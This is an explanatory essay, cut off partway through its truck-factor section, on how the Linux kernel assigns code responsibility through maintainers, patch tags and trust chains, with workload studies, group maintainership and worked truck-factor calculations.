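# Code ownership, maintainer hierarchies and knowledge concentration in the Linux kernel and other large projects

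## How the Linux kernel assigns responsibility for its code

The Linux kernel is the central program of the Linux operating system. It divides a computer's memory and processor time among other programs and operates the hardware, from disks and network cards to phone sensors. Linus Torvalds released the first version, with about ten thousand lines of code, in 1991. The 2016 version had 22.3 million lines, according to *On the Scalability of Linux Kernel Maintainers' Work* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2017).

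Nobody knows all of a program as large as the Linux kernel. Its developers divide it into subsystems, such as networking or memory management, and most subsystems have a maintainer, who decides which changes to accept and is responsible for that part. Some people think this lets the kernel grow without limit, because no maintainer needs to know more than a part. Others think it leaves too much knowledge with too few people. Still others think its success depends entirely on whether the maintainers of connected parts talk to each other. The same question has recently come up in AI research, where some people hope to explain very large models piece by piece.

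### Patches, commits and review

Programmers write source code as text in files and directories. Version control software stores those files with a record of every change, including who made it, when, and the stated reason. The kernel's developers have used a version control program called git since 2005. A set of files with its history is called a repository, though kernel developers often say "tree". Anyone may copy the kernel's repository and alter the copy.

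To get a change into the official kernel, a developer submits a patch, which lists the lines to remove and add below an explanation of the change. Other developers then review the patch and may object to it, ask for changes or approve it. When someone with the authority to accept the patch does so, it becomes a commit, a permanent entry in the kernel's history. Most of this happens by plain-text e-mail, so that reviewers can quote a line of code and comment underneath.

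The Linux kernel's *Documentation / process / submitting-patches.rst* (2025) sets out the rules for patches. A patch should make one logical change, small enough for a reviewer to verify, and the kernel must still build and run after each patch in a series. These rules are intended to let a reviewer judge a change without first mastering the program around it. The patch's explanation should also make sense years later to a competent reader who has forgotten the discussion, so some of what the author knew stays in the commit history after the author has moved on.

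### One entry in the MAINTAINERS file

The kernel's public MAINTAINERS file lists areas of the code, with the people responsible for each area and the files it includes. *MAINTAINERS truth and fiction* (Corbet, 2021) counts 2,280 entries in the file. Some entries cover a whole subsystem, and many cover a single driver, the code that operates one kind of device.

A fairly typical entry in the August 2026 copy of the Linux kernel's *List of maintainers* is headed "ACPI PMIC DRIVERS". ACPI is a standard that a computer's built-in firmware uses to describe the hardware and its power controls to the operating system. A PMIC is a chip that manages the power supply.

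| Field | In this entry | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| M | Rafael J. Wysocki, Len Brown | The maintainers, to whom contributors address patches |
| R | Andy Shevchenko, Mika Westerberg | Designated reviewers, who should receive a copy |
| L | linux-acpi | The mailing list for this area |
| S | Supported | The status: someone receives pay for looking after the code |
| Q | The linux-acpi page on Patchwork | A website that tracks patches sent to the list |
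| B | The kernel's Bugzilla | Where users report bugs |
| T | Wysocki's linux-pm repository, in git | Where accepted patches for this area collect |
| F | `drivers/acpi/pmic/` | The files covered: everything in that directory and below |

The status field has four other values. "Maintained" means that someone looks after the code, whether or not they are paid. "Odd Fixes" means that the maintainer has little time for it. "Orphan" means that the code has no maintainer, and "Obsolete" usually means that the kernel has a better replacement elsewhere. The five values describe the attention and money that code receives, not how well anyone knows it.

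File patterns can be broad or narrow. A trailing slash includes every subdirectory, an asterisk matches any run of characters, and an X line excludes files, so an entry can cover all of `net/` except `net/ipv6/`. A few entries list no files. The entry for address space layout randomization, for example, lists only its maintainer, Jiri Kosina, and its status. This defence, which makes it hard for an attacker to guess where things are in memory, involves code maintained by many people.

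The Linux kernel's *Feature and driver maintainers* describes the author of a piece of code as the natural choice to maintain it, provided the author has the time and interest. All code, however trivial, should have at least two maintainers, and they must be human beings because nobody can build trust with a mailing list. Some entries in the MAINTAINERS file nevertheless give a company's group address. The document compares the position to an on-call rotation. Maintainers must review every patch that touches only their driver, respond to bug reports, and answer within two working days to a few weeks, depending on the subsystem. A subsystem maintainer may remove an inactive driver maintainer from the file, and may remove code that nobody maintains.

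### From a changed file to a list of people

The MAINTAINERS file has more than two thousand entries, so looking up the right people by hand is tedious. The kernel includes a script, `get_maintainer.pl`, that does it. When a developer runs the script on a patch, it identifies the files the patch changes, compares each path with the patterns in MAINTAINERS, and prints the names, addresses and mailing lists from every matching entry.

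If the patch changes `drivers/acpi/pmic/intel_pmic.c`, the path matches both the entry above and the general "ACPI" entry, whose pattern `drivers/acpi/` covers all subdirectories. The developer therefore gets Wysocki (a maintainer under both entries), Brown (a maintainer under one and a reviewer under the other), then Shevchenko and Westerberg, and the linux-acpi mailing list. The overlap seems deliberate, since the maintainers list has a note at the top instructing readers to look for the most precise area first.

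Two further kinds of pattern are the K line and the N line. A K line matches words inside the patch or the file, so a maintainer can hear about every use of a certain function. An N line matches any path that contains a given string, such as the name of a family of chips. For an N match, the script by default also searches the git history and adds people who have signed earlier commits to the file, a step it skips for an ordinary F match. The script can thus draw on two sources, a list of people who have agreed to answer for the code and a record of people who once worked on it. If neither yields a maintainer, the Linux kernel's patch guide names Andrew Morton, a long-standing senior developer, as maintainer of last resort.

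### The route of one driver patch

In the spring of 2026 the kernel gained support for the ADXL371, an accelerometer made by the chip company Analog Devices. The kernel already had a driver for a similar chip, the ADXL372, and on 2 March Miclaus (2026), in *[PATCH 0/3] iio*, proposed extending it to support both. By convention, "0/3" in the subject line marks the cover letter for a series of three patches, and "iio" stands for industrial I/O, the subsystem that handles such sensors.

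Antoniu Miclaus, who uses an Analog Devices email address, was one of the driver's four listed maintainers by August 2026. An older copy of the Linux kernel's *List of maintainers* names only Michael Hennerich. The driver's entry gives no mailing list or repository, which is usual for a small driver because its maintainers use those of the larger subsystem.

Review took nineteen days and several rounds. When Miclaus (2026, *[PATCH v4 0/4] iio*) posted the fourth version on 21 March, the series had grown to four patches and the latest corrections were small, such as removing a few redundant checks. The main patch (Miclaus, 2026, *[PATCH v4 4/4] iio*) describes how the new chip differs from the old, mostly in its sampling rates and timers. According to the patch, a fault in all current ADXL371 chips misaligns the data in their internal buffer, so the driver leaves the buffer switched off for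 this model.

Jonathan Cameron, who runs the industrial I/O repository, accepted the series the same day. Cameron (2026) replied to the list that Miclaus seemed to have dealt with comments from a reviewer named Andy, that nothing else was outstanding, and that there was no need to wait for a final reply from Andy. Cameron committed the series 78 minutes after the author's final version, according to the timestamps in the Linux kernel (2026) history. That is quick, but reviewers would have done most of their checking on the earlier versions.

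On 29 March, Greg Kroah-Hartman merged Cameron's batch of sensor changes into char-misc, a repository that gathers several small driver subsystems (Linux kernel, 2026). The dates make it almost certain that this batch included the ADXL371 patch.

Repositories such as char-misc also feed linux-next, a trial version of the kernel as it should look after the next round of merging. It is meant to expose conflicts between the work of maintainers responsible for different parts. The report for 28 July 2026 by Brown (2026), in *linux-next*, describes problems between repositories that each had their own maintainer. The Bluetooth repository conflicted with the main kernel, and a file system repository had fixed one build failure but had a new one. Another conflict was so complex that Mark Brown used the previous day's copy and put off resolving it until the next morning.

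New work enters the main repository only during the merge window, which lasts about two weeks at the start of each release cycle. Six to ten weeks of fixes follow before the release. On 24 April, during the window for version 7.1, Greg KH (2026), in *[GIT PULL] Char/Misc/IIO driver changes for 7.1-rc1*, asked Torvalds to merge char-misc. He described the changes as "all tiny" and noted that all had already been in linux-next, in a message preserved in the Linux kernel's *Merge tag 'char-misc-7.1-rc1'*. The accelerometer patch is now part of Linux kernel version 7.1 (2026), less than eight weeks after Miclaus first posted it.

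Only Torvalds can merge into the main repository, but he chooses very few of the patches himself. The Linux kernel's *How the development process works* reports that he directly picked 112 of the more than 9,500 patches in version 2.6.38, from 2011. The rest arrived in pull requests like Kroah-Hartman's. Torvalds sometimes looks at these closely, but he usually trusts the maintainers who send them, and they trust the maintainers below them, which is why the developers call the arrangement a chain of trust. The chain rarely has more than two or three links. Here the links were Cameron and Kroah-Hartman, and the patch reached Torvalds as a small part of a large pull request.

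### What the tags on a commit certify

Kernel developers end a patch description with short lines called tags, each naming a person and their role. The patch guide defines each tag.

"Signed-off-by" is a legal statement. A contributor who adds the line certifies having written the patch or having the right to submit it under an open-source licence. Each person who then passes the patch on adds another line, so the lines, read from top to bottom, show the patch's real route. When Shi Hao corrected the spelling "celcius" in a comment in March 2026, the commit in the Linux kernel history had two of these lines, Shi Hao's and then Cameron's. Cameron's line records the patch's origin and handling rather than a judgement of its quality, although Cameron probably would not have accepted a bad patch.

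An "Acked-by" tag records that someone with a stake in the affected code, most often its maintainer, approves of a patch they neither wrote nor forwarded. It implies some review, possibly a light one. When a patch crosses several subsystems, the tag usually covers only the named person's part. For example, Rothwell (2025), in *linux-next*, announced that Mark Brown would take over maintenance of the linux-next repository on 16 January 2026. A month or so later, Randy Dunlap sent a patch to delete Stephen Rothwell's name from the repository's MAINTAINERS entry. Rothwell replied with an Acked-by and a suggestion about updating the CREDITS file, where the kernel's developers list past contributors. Corbet (2026) applied the patch on 23 February.

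To give the stronger "Reviewed-by" tag, a reviewer must state that they have carried out a technical review, that they have sent any concerns to the author and are satisfied with the response, and that the change is worthwhile and has no known problems that would count against it. The reviewer explicitly does not guarantee that the code will do what its author intends. Anyone who has done the work may offer the tag, but it carries more weight from reviewers "known to understand the subject area", which other developers judge by reputation.

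The three tags record the right to submit, consent, and a careful reading. A maintainer who remembers the people named in the tags can infer a good deal about who understands the code, but an outsider cannot infer this by counting tags.

### Kinds of ownership

Programmers distinguish three kinds of code ownership. Under strong ownership, only a module's owner may change it, and everyone else has to ask the owner to make changes. Under weak ownership, each module has an owner who monitors it, but others may change it too, usually after talking to the owner. Under collective ownership, the whole team is responsible for all the code, and any member may change any of it.

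The kernel is closest to weak ownership. Anyone may write a patch for any file, and developers regularly make sweeping changes across hundreds of drivers. Driver maintainers can choose whether to review these changes. A patch normally needs a maintainer to accept it into a repository, but the developers describe subsystem maintainers as gatekeepers only "in a loose way". `get_maintainer.pl` produces a list of addresses, and no software stops a more senior maintainer from accepting a patch over the objections of the people on that list.

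Other large projects use software to enforce owners' approval of changes. Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, keeps files named OWNERS in its directories, each listing the people who may approve changes there. The project's software blocks a change until an owner of each file it touches has approved it. Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, also uses OWNERS files but divides the review between two roles. Reviewers check the quality of the code, approvers decide whether the project should accept it, and a bot merges the change once both have agreed. Outsiders can still write patches for either project, so neither practises strong ownership in the strict sense.

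In many studies, "code ownership" means the share of a file's changes made by its largest contributor, calculated from the commit history. Somebody can own 80 per cent of a file in this sense and have no responsibility for it.

### Responsibility, authorship and understanding

Being responsible for code means committing to review patches and deal with bugs on an ongoing basis. Kernel developers record this commitment, which has a start and an end, in the MAINTAINERS file. Git stores the author's name with each commit, recording who wrote the code, a fact about the past that later events can't change. The kernel has no register of who understands the code, meaning who can now predict how it will behave, explain why it has the form it has, and tell which changes would break it.

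The same person may have all three, and for a small driver probably does, but they can easily be split among different people. Some kernel maintainers write no code, as Zhou and colleagues point out, and more than three quarters of the files have several maintainers, who may not know a given file equally well. Corbet, whose entry covers the entire documentation directory, readily admits to not really maintaining many of the files in it. Miclaus wrote the accelerometer patch, but Cameron took it into the sensor repository and so has to answer for it there. A reviewer might not discover from the driver that the chip's buffer misaligns data unless someone familiar with the chip had written it down, because that is a fact about the hardware.

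Kernel developers treat authorship, maintainership and knowledge of the code as evidence for one another. Their stated reason for making the author the maintainer is that the author is "intimately familiar with the code", and the Linux kernel's guidance lists never having written any of the code as a red flag in a candidate. This is a sensible way to choose a maintainer but a riskier way to identify who understands a file today, because the author may have written it ten years ago and forgotten most of it, while a maintainer who wrote none of it may have learned it thoroughly by reading other people's patches.

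## The case that understanding can be divided among maintainers

A maintainer who has forgotten half of a driver can usually relearn it if the driver can be understood without the rest of the kernel. People who think the kernel's division of responsibility scales rely on that condition, and on maintainers of different parts having good reason to believe one another.

### Hiding decisions inside modules

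The computer scientist David Parnas gave the standard argument for dividing up a program in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972). For Parnas, a module is a piece of work that one person or team can take on, and a good module hides a design decision from everyone else. Other programmers use it only through its interface, which lists the operations it offers and what each one does.

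Parnas's example is a small indexing program that rotates the words of each line of text in every possible way and sorts the results alphabetically. The line "memory management code" also appears as "management code memory" and "code memory management", so a reader can find it under any of its words. The obvious design has one module for each step: reading, rotating, sorting and printing. These modules all work on the same tables in memory, so anyone writing one of them has to know how the tables pack letters together. In the design Parnas prefers, a single module stores the text, and the others call it to get a particular letter of a particular word. Changing the packing later means rewriting every module in the first design but only one in the second.

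Parnas also expected modules to make programs easier to understand, because a person could study them one at a time. He thought his first design could be understood only as a whole, since the printing module used tables whose layout depended on how the other modules worked. He acknowledged that this was a subjective judgement, and the paper includes no experiment in which programmers tried to learn the two designs.

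The kernel's file systems illustrate this idea well. A file system determines how files are laid out on a disk, and the kernel supports dozens of them. They all sit beneath a common layer, the virtual file system, which defines operations such as opening or renaming a file. A program can therefore rename a file in the same way whichever file system holds it. In *The Linux Edge* (1999), Torvalds wrote that open-source development depends on this kind of modularity, because otherwise people can't work in parallel and he would have to check every changed file for effects elsewhere. He could accept a new file system without fully trusting the code, since it wouldn't affect anyone who didn't use it.

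Contributors have mostly specialised accordingly. Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing Code Authorship*, classified 62 per cent of the kernel's authors as specialists.

The boundaries are much weaker in the code that everything else depends on. Torvalds (2018), in *community management/subsystem governance*, told other maintainers that changes inside one file system or driver seldom affect anything else, and that developers can test a file system with a fairly narrow set of tests. A change to a common layer is far more painful because it affects many file systems or drivers and is much harder to test. He recalled that power management work more than ten years earlier had touched every driver and caused bugs for most of a decade.

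He also described a problem that a clean interface doesn't solve. The scheduler, which decides which program runs next, and the memory management code must perform well under very different loads. For some years people proposed scheduler changes that suited their own loads without appreciating that other people's were different. Parnas's method can hide how the scheduler chooses a program, but how well it chooses still affects everyone who runs the kernel. To judge a change to such code, a maintainer needs to know a good deal about how other people use their computers.

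### Relying on people who have the evidence

Even with perfect modules, somebody has to decide whether to accept work they haven't checked. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that if Alice has good reasons to believe that Bob has good reasons to believe something, then Alice has good reasons to believe it too, even if she has never seen Bob's evidence and couldn't follow it. For example, it is rational for a patient to accept a competent doctor's diagnosis.

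Hardwig thought experts depend on each other in the same way. He discussed a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment or vouched for every step. He argued that if their result counts as knowledge, then either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or the group as a whole knows it. He suggested that the second option might be easier to accept, because it keeps the old idea that whoever knows something must have the evidence for it.

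Mathematics has a larger example. Groups describe symmetries, and all finite groups are built from finite simple groups, much as whole numbers are built from primes. A theorem classifies all the finite simple groups into 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions. About a hundred mathematicians proved it in hundreds of papers totaling more than ten thousand pages. Most people who use the theorem have read very little of the proof.

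This division of labour worked, but one part of the proof took much longer than expected. Daniel Gorenstein, who had planned the proof, announced in the early 1980s that it was complete, but one case relied on an unfinished manuscript. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004 with a proof of well over a thousand pages. Meanwhile, other mathematicians had kept using the theorem. Specialists knew about the gap, but people who relied only on the announcement had no easy way to find out about it.

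Another worry is that few people could reconstruct the proof. Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon began publishing a shorter, unified version in 1994, and the series reached its tenth volume in 2023. Stephen Ornes, in *Researchers Race to Rescue the Enormous Theorem before Its Giant Proof Vanishes* (2015), described ageing specialists trying to write the argument down in a usable form while they still could. Thousands of mathematicians had been able to use the result on trust, but doing so hadn't trained anyone to replace the people who understood why it was true.

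A mathematician who relies on someone else's lemma has its exact statement, which works like one of Parnas's interfaces. Kernel interfaces are vaguer and change more often. For example, *Kernel development* (Corbet 2016) reported that developers had given the rename operation an extra argument and removed the old version, which affected every file system still using it. But people run the kernel every day and complain when it breaks, so a mistake in it is often found sooner than a gap in a proof.

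### How far trust extends in the kernel

Torvalds made the case for delegation in a 2002 mailing list thread, *A modest proposal*, after critics accused him of dropping patches. He said that he could work with a limited number of people, who could each work with a limited number of their own. He dealt directly with a "small group" of ten to twenty people, rather than all 300 then on the maintainers list.

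Dave Airlie, who maintains the graphics subsystem with Simona Vetter, has a circle of about the same size. He said in Software Engineering Radio's *Dave Airlie on Linux Kernel Maintenance* (2026) that he works with 15 to 20 people every week or two. If everyone in the hierarchy dealt with fifteen people below them, two levels would reach 15 × 15 = 225 people and three levels would reach 3,375. The kernel has about 2,000 contributors per release, so three levels would be enough, and if the project outgrew them it could add a fourth without enlarging anyone's circle. The real hierarchy is much less regular, but being able to add levels in this way is the main reason to expect it to scale.

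Airlie's case also shows how little the person at the top may need to know. He helped to run the graphics subsystem (historically named "DRM") successfully while underestimating its size by a factor of three. He had always told people that it had about 100 developers per release, but when he counted them, he found between 300 and 346 in each of six recent versions, or 15 to 16 per cent of all kernel contributors (Airlie 2026, *drm subsystem contributor numbers*).

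Airlie doesn't review most of what he sends to Torvalds either, because the pull requests are too large. He checks that the code builds and trusts the maintainers below him to review it. Bruce Fields, who maintained the kernel's NFS file server, described the same convention in the comments on LWN's news item *Vetter* (2018). He wrote that if he were willing to review individual patches, he might as well apply them himself. So when one maintainer pulled from another, he would take it as a strong hint that the one pulling had not reviewed the work.

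This is Hardwig's principle applied several times in a row, and it is reasonable as long as each person has grounds for trusting the next. Kernel maintainers have some grounds, because they have worked together for years, the reviews are on public mailing lists, and a bad pull request soon causes trouble. But maintainers mostly tell the next person up that the code is fit to merge, not how it works. Airlie can have excellent reasons to believe that a driver works and still be unable to explain how. He would have to ask someone lower down, and that person would have to be available and remember.

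### Whether maintainers' work has grown

If delegation works, the load on each maintainer should stay roughly level as the kernel grows. Zhou and colleagues tested this using a copy of the main repository they made in January 2017. They used the MAINTAINERS file and the kernel's lookup script to work out who had maintained each file in every month since April 2009. They also interviewed four maintainers.

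The researchers measured a maintainer's monthly workload by the number of files maintained, the number of commits to those files, and the number of people who wrote the commits. The number of people matters because a maintainer has to get used to each contributor's habits. Since most files have several maintainers, the researchers divided each file's work equally among them.

Their example is a maintainer who shares one file with one colleague and a second file with two. During the month, one author changes the first file twice, and six authors each change the second file once.

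| Measure | First file (half share) | Second file (one-third share) | Maintainer's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 1/2 | 1/3 | 5/6 |
| Commits | 1/2 × 2 = 1 | 1/3 × 6 = 2 | 3 |
| Authors | 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 | 1/3 × 6 = 2 | 2.5 |

The maintainers' shares add up to the true total for the month, so nothing is counted twice. The division reduces the average driver maintainer's count from 112.8 files to 25.4.

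The researchers treated seven of the kernel's top-level directories as modules and assigned each maintainer to the one where they had the most files. The table gives the average monthly workload in each, with the median in brackets.

| Module | What it contains | Files per maintainer | Commits per maintainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| drivers | Code for hardware devices | 25.4 (3.3) | 4.9 (0.4) |
| arch | Code for each type of processor | 80.3 (6.5) | 5.7 (0.5) |
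| fs | File systems | 21 (10) | 5.8 (1) |
| net | Network protocols | 20.1 (7) | 5.9 (1) |
| sound | Audio | 47 (1) | 5.9 (0.3) |
| kernel | The kernel's central functions | 2.8 (1) | 3.5 (1) |
| mm | Memory management | 0.9 (0.5) | 1.8 (0.8) |

The kernel grew a great deal over the period. The number of people writing driver code each year, for instance, doubled from 1,500 in 2009 to 3,000 in 2016. But the number of maintainers rose faster than the number of commits or authors, so the average maintainer's workload held steady in most modules and fell in the sound and processor code. Sound had 19 maintainers in 2009 and 58 in 2016.

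This is good evidence that the project kept finding people to list as maintainers, but weaker evidence that they shared the work. In the LWN discussion, Vetter pointed out that plenty of developers submit one driver, get an entry in the MAINTAINERS file and then disappear. Each of them lowers the average workload without doing any maintenance. Dividing each file equally among its maintainers has a similar effect, because it gives an inactive maintainer the same share as a colleague who does all the work.

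The gap between the averages and medians in the table also suggests that a few people do far more work than the rest. In drivers, about 10 per cent of the maintainers did 80 per cent of the work. In most other modules, 20 to 40 per cent of the maintainers did that share. In memory management, it took 80 per cent of the maintainers, so they shared the work almost equally.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the contrast partly to the structure of the code. A driver is fairly self-contained, so one developer can add it with little help, and hardware companies pay people to do so. Each year, between 400 and 600 people contributed to drivers for less than a month and then left, compared with fewer than ten for memory management. Memory management is a small module at the centre of the kernel, and one maintainer they interviewed described its developers as much more specialised and experienced than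 ordinary driver developers. None of its files had the status "Supported", which means that someone is paid to maintain the code.

So the kernel has grown mainly where Parnas's conditions hold best. Companies can add drivers almost indefinitely, because each new driver requires little from the people who maintain the others. The central code has grown much less, and its few maintainers are harder to replace. Dividing the kernel into parts has let it become enormous without a matching increase in the number of people who understand the central code.

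Some maintainers felt overworked. Wolfram Sang maintained the code for I2C, a simple connection between chips. In a 2016 talk that Corbet reported, Sang said that unprocessed patches were piling up in almost every subsystem he had examined, and that the ext4 file system had a backlog of about 800. To his surprise, his own subsystem accepted patches about as fast as it had three years earlier, though the work had come to feel much worse. Corbet noted that this measure misses rejected and lost patches, and any time that earlier versions of a patch spent waiting. The study by Zhou and colleagues also counts only accepted commits, so it omits maintainers' work on patches they rejected.

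### Why four maintainers do about twice the work of one

Adding maintainers to the same files is an obvious remedy for overwork. Zhou and colleagues used a regression, a statistical method that relates one quantity to several others, to estimate how much it helps. Each observation was one maintainer's work in one module during one month. They related the maintainer's share of the work to the average number of maintainers on those files, allowing for differences between individuals and between modules.

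They found that a person's share falls as the number of maintainers rises, approximately in proportion to the square root. If a sole maintainer's output is 1 and a file has *n* maintainers, then:

- each maintainer's output is about n^(−1/2)
- the group's output is n × n^(−1/2) = n^(1/2), the square root of n.

Two maintainers therefore handle about 1.4 times as much as one, and four handle about twice as much. The exponent was not exactly −0.5 for any of the three measures, so the figure for four maintainers varies slightly between them.

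| Measure of output | Estimated exponent for one person | Output of four maintainers compared with one |
|---|---|---|
| Files | −0.41 | 2.3 times |
| Commits | −0.54 | 1.9 times |
| Authors | −0.59 | 1.8 times |

The estimated exponents lie about halfway between 0 and −1. At 0, every additional maintainer would handle as much work as a sole maintainer, and at −1, additional maintainers would make no difference to the total.

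The regression does not establish that a subsystem can double its output by going from one maintainer to four. Busy files may attract more maintainers, in which case adding three maintainers to a quiet driver would not increase its output. The adjustments for individuals and modules don't rule this out, because the same person can maintain busy files and quiet ones in the same module.

The researchers counted commits to a maintainer's files, which is also a loose measure of "output". Other people write many of those commits, and a corrected spelling counts as much as a redesign. The count doesn't distinguish a maintainer who studied a change closely from one who barely looked at it. The square-root result would be the same whether four maintainers each understood a quarter of a subsystem or all understood the whole of it, although the difference matters a great deal when one of them leaves.

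### Sharing one subsystem among many committers

In the write-up of *Maintainers Don't Scale*, Vetter (2017) thinks the kernel has been divided into too many small areas, each with its own maintainer. Vetter accepts that the hierarchy can handle a very large number of contributors, but argues that it handles their work inefficiently. A developer who can't get patches merged often becomes the maintainer of a small area, which adds another repository and another busy person in charge. Adding even a simple graphics driver could require preparatory patches in five repositories. Some of their maintainers collected patches only once per release, which could delay the work by up to three months, and at any given time at least one maintainer was likely to be away.

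Group maintainership is the main alternative. Under this model, as Pinheiro and Meirelles describe it in *Understanding Group Maintainership Model in the Linux Kernel Development*, regular contributors review and accept patches themselves, while the maintainer's job becomes more administrative. According to Vetter, only three parts of the kernel had adopted some form of it by 2017: the code for x86 processors and some of the central kernel, the code for ARM chips, and graphics.

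The most radical version began in the Intel graphics driver, i915. Vetter was its only maintainer, so it had a truck factor of one, and work stopped whenever Vetter was unavailable. At a meeting of kernel developers in 2015, Torvalds said he had come to like group maintainership. Vetter couldn't find a co-maintainer, but about 15 developers were willing to commit patches, and Vetter gave them all permission for a trial of one release.

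In the slides for *Maintainers Don't Scale*, Vetter (2016) reported that "disaster failed to materialize" and described very happy contributors and "a bored maintainer". By the following year 19 people could commit to the driver's repository, and authors committed 70 per cent of the patches themselves. Vetter still prepared the pull requests, coordinated with other subsystems, and took the blame when something went wrong.

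Other developers may have read a patch even when its author commits it. The *drm-intel Committer Guidelines* require committers to have confidence in a patch in proportion to its complexity and likely effects, and to document that confidence with tags such as "Reviewed-by". They advise anyone unsure to leave the decision to the maintainers. Vetter told Corbet that the system also needs a stable team, good documentation and thorough testing before each commit. Because so many people work from the same repository, nobody can quietly remove a mistake from its history later. If a developer fully disagrees with a patch, the default is to leave it out.

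Vetter sees review as a way to spread knowledge as well as catch errors. He says that at first perhaps only the author understands a piece of code, and even that isn't a given. After a good review, at least two people should understand it fully, including the unusual cases. This is the best argument that group maintainership divides understanding and not just labour, but it depends entirely on the quality of the reviews, which tags don't show.

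The tags do suggest that graphics developers at least checked each other's work more often. Vetter looked at patches that maintainers had both written and committed themselves. Outside graphics, about 75 per cent of these had no recorded review by anyone else, and even in central parts of the kernel such as memory management, about 70 per cent had none. In graphics the figure was 25 per cent, and in the Intel driver it was below 3 per cent.

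In the later *Linux Kernel Maintainer Statistics*, Vetter counted the same kind of patch differently, treating a commit with the same author and committer as a sign that this person was acting as a maintainer. Such commits were a shrinking share of the total outside graphics, and Vetter inferred that the kernel wasn't training enough new maintainers. If the trend continued, Vetter expected that by about 2025 large numbers of maintainers would do nothing except hold up other people's work, and that the community would probably end up "imploding under its own bureaucratic weight".

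Paolo Bonzini, who maintains KVM, the kernel's support for virtual machines, raised several objections in the comments at LWN. He wrote that a more senior maintainer might review a patch when merging it, leaving only the merge as a record, and that many of the unreviewed patches might be trivial fixes. He added that maintainers can be useful without writing code, and that newcomers can become the acknowledged experts on a file without becoming maintainers. He liked group maintainership, but noted that more maintainers bring more overhead.

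Vetter replied that senior maintainers rarely looked that closely, since few would reject a hundred-patch pull request over one unreviewed patch. Fields's and Airlie's accounts of what a pull means support Vetter on this point. But Bonzini seems to have been closer to the truth about the forecast itself. Vetter admitted that counting these commits was "a pretty lousy metric" for the number of maintainers, chosen because the alternatives were worse. The kernel has not imploded. A collapse would have been hard to miss, and the kernel still had about 2,000 contributors per release in the spring of 2026, though that doesn't show that its maintainers are coping well.

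An independent study supports Vetter's account of the Intel driver. *Scaling open source communities* (Tan, Zhou and Fitzgerald, 2020) examined pressure on maintainers, delays in accepting patches, review complexity and quality assurance. It found that the burden on maintainers fell significantly after the change, and that the model could accommodate more committers. In an earlier message to kernel developers, *Ask for your comment for our research*, Tan (2018) reported that the busiest maintainer was doing a smaller proportion of the reviews and that patches waited less time for review.

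The study compared one driver before and after a change, and that driver was unusual. Intel employed many of its developers, and they had been reviewing each other's patches for years before Vetter gave them permission to commit. Tan and colleagues think the model suits overloaded subsystems that already have trustworthy candidates, and they don't recommend it for everyone. They think its success depends on strict review, testing before each commit, and tools that prevent common mistakes. They also analysed the network of contributors in other subsystems to identify possible committers, and asked the maintainers by e-mail whether the suggestions made sense.

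Other maintainers had already doubted that they had such people. When Corbet suggested the idea to the developers at Sang's talk, most were sceptical that it could work outside the Intel driver. Rafael Wysocki, the power management maintainer, had to reject patches from the maintainers below him fairly often, so he thought relatively few of them could be trusted with full commit access. Even Sang, who wanted help with reviewing, planned to remain the only committer for his subsystem.

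The graphics subsystem now uses the model for more than one driver. Airlie told Software Engineering Radio that perhaps 30 to 40 people take part, compared with three in the early x86 group, and that he has had to give up some of his habits to make it work. But graphics maintainers can choose from more than 300 contributors per release, while the maintainer of a driver that nobody else understands has no one who could safely be given commit rights.

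## The case that too few people hold the knowledge

Programmers have worried for decades about projects that depend on one person. In *If Guido was hit by a bus?*, Michael McLay (1994) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asked Python users to imagine reading that the language's creator, Guido van Rossum, had died unexpectedly. McLay had just been to a meeting where the main objection to Python was its dependence on van Rossum. He thought someone else would probably take the language over, but that managers would still want to know who owned it and whom they could hold accountable.

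Powers (1994) replied in *Re: If Guido was hit by a bus?* that Python was small enough for a company to revise its own copy. LeBlanc's *Python Risk* quotes a 2001 message in which Tim Peters, another Python developer, gave a different answer. Peters expected "no lack of programmers" to keep Python going, but thought it would splinter into rival versions without van Rossum's ability to say no. Powers was thinking about who could learn the code, and Peters about who could settle arguments over it. The measure researchers later developed deals almost entirely with knowledge of the code.

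### From a joke to a definition

The truck factor, or bus factor, is the smallest number of developers whose loss would put a project in serious trouble. Supporters of agile methods, which favour small teams and frequent changes, popularised the term. Calculating it requires deciding what counts as knowing a piece of code and what counts as serious trouble.

In 2010, a group led by Nico Zazworka proposed what was probably the first formal definition. They chose a fraction of the files that somebody on the team must still know, and asked how many developers the project could lose before the share of known files fell below it. They tried this on five small student projects. Their definition treats everyone who has ever edited a file as knowing it, so a person who corrects one spelling mistake counts as much as the person who wrote the rest.

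The calculation also takes too long for a large project, because it has to test every possible group of departing developers. A project with 230 contributors has more than 113 million groups of four. In *A Comparison of Three Algorithms for Computing Truck Factors*, Ferreira, Valente and Ferreira (2017) ran it on 35 projects and got an answer for only one, which had 21 contributors. They stopped the other runs after three days.

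There were also no reliable thresholds for judging whether a project's truck factor was good, so Marchetto, in an early paper, tried to work out the highest truck factor a project could achieve.

### Scoring authorship

Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, offered a method that runs quickly on large projects and gives more credit to people who have done more work. It starts by listing the project's source files, leaving out documentation and code copied from elsewhere. It then merges developers who appear under several names, and calculates a degree of authorship (DOA) for every developer who has changed each file:

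DOA = 3.293 + 1.098 FA + 0.164 DL − 0.321 ln(1 + AC)

- FA (first authorship) is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise.
- DL (deliveries) is the number of times the developer has changed the file since.
- AC (acceptances) is the number of changes by everybody else.

The weights come from an earlier experiment with professional Java programmers. Creating a file adds almost as much to the score as changing it seven times. Other people's changes reduce the score, but each one reduces it less than the one before because of the logarithm.

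A developer counts as an author of a file only if their score is at least 3.293 and more than 75 per cent of the highest score for that file. Suppose Ana creates a file and then changes it 10 times, while Ben changes it 12 times.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3.293 | 3.293 |
| Creating the file | 1.098 | 0 |
| Own changes | 0.164 × 10 = 1.640 | 0.164 × 12 = 1.968 |
| Other people's changes | −0.321 × ln 13 = −0.823 | −0.321 × ln 11 = −0.770 |
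| Score | 5.21 | 4.49 |
| Share of the highest score | 100% | 86% |

Both pass, so the file has two authors. If Carla then changes it twice, her score is only about 2.61, so she doesn't become an author.

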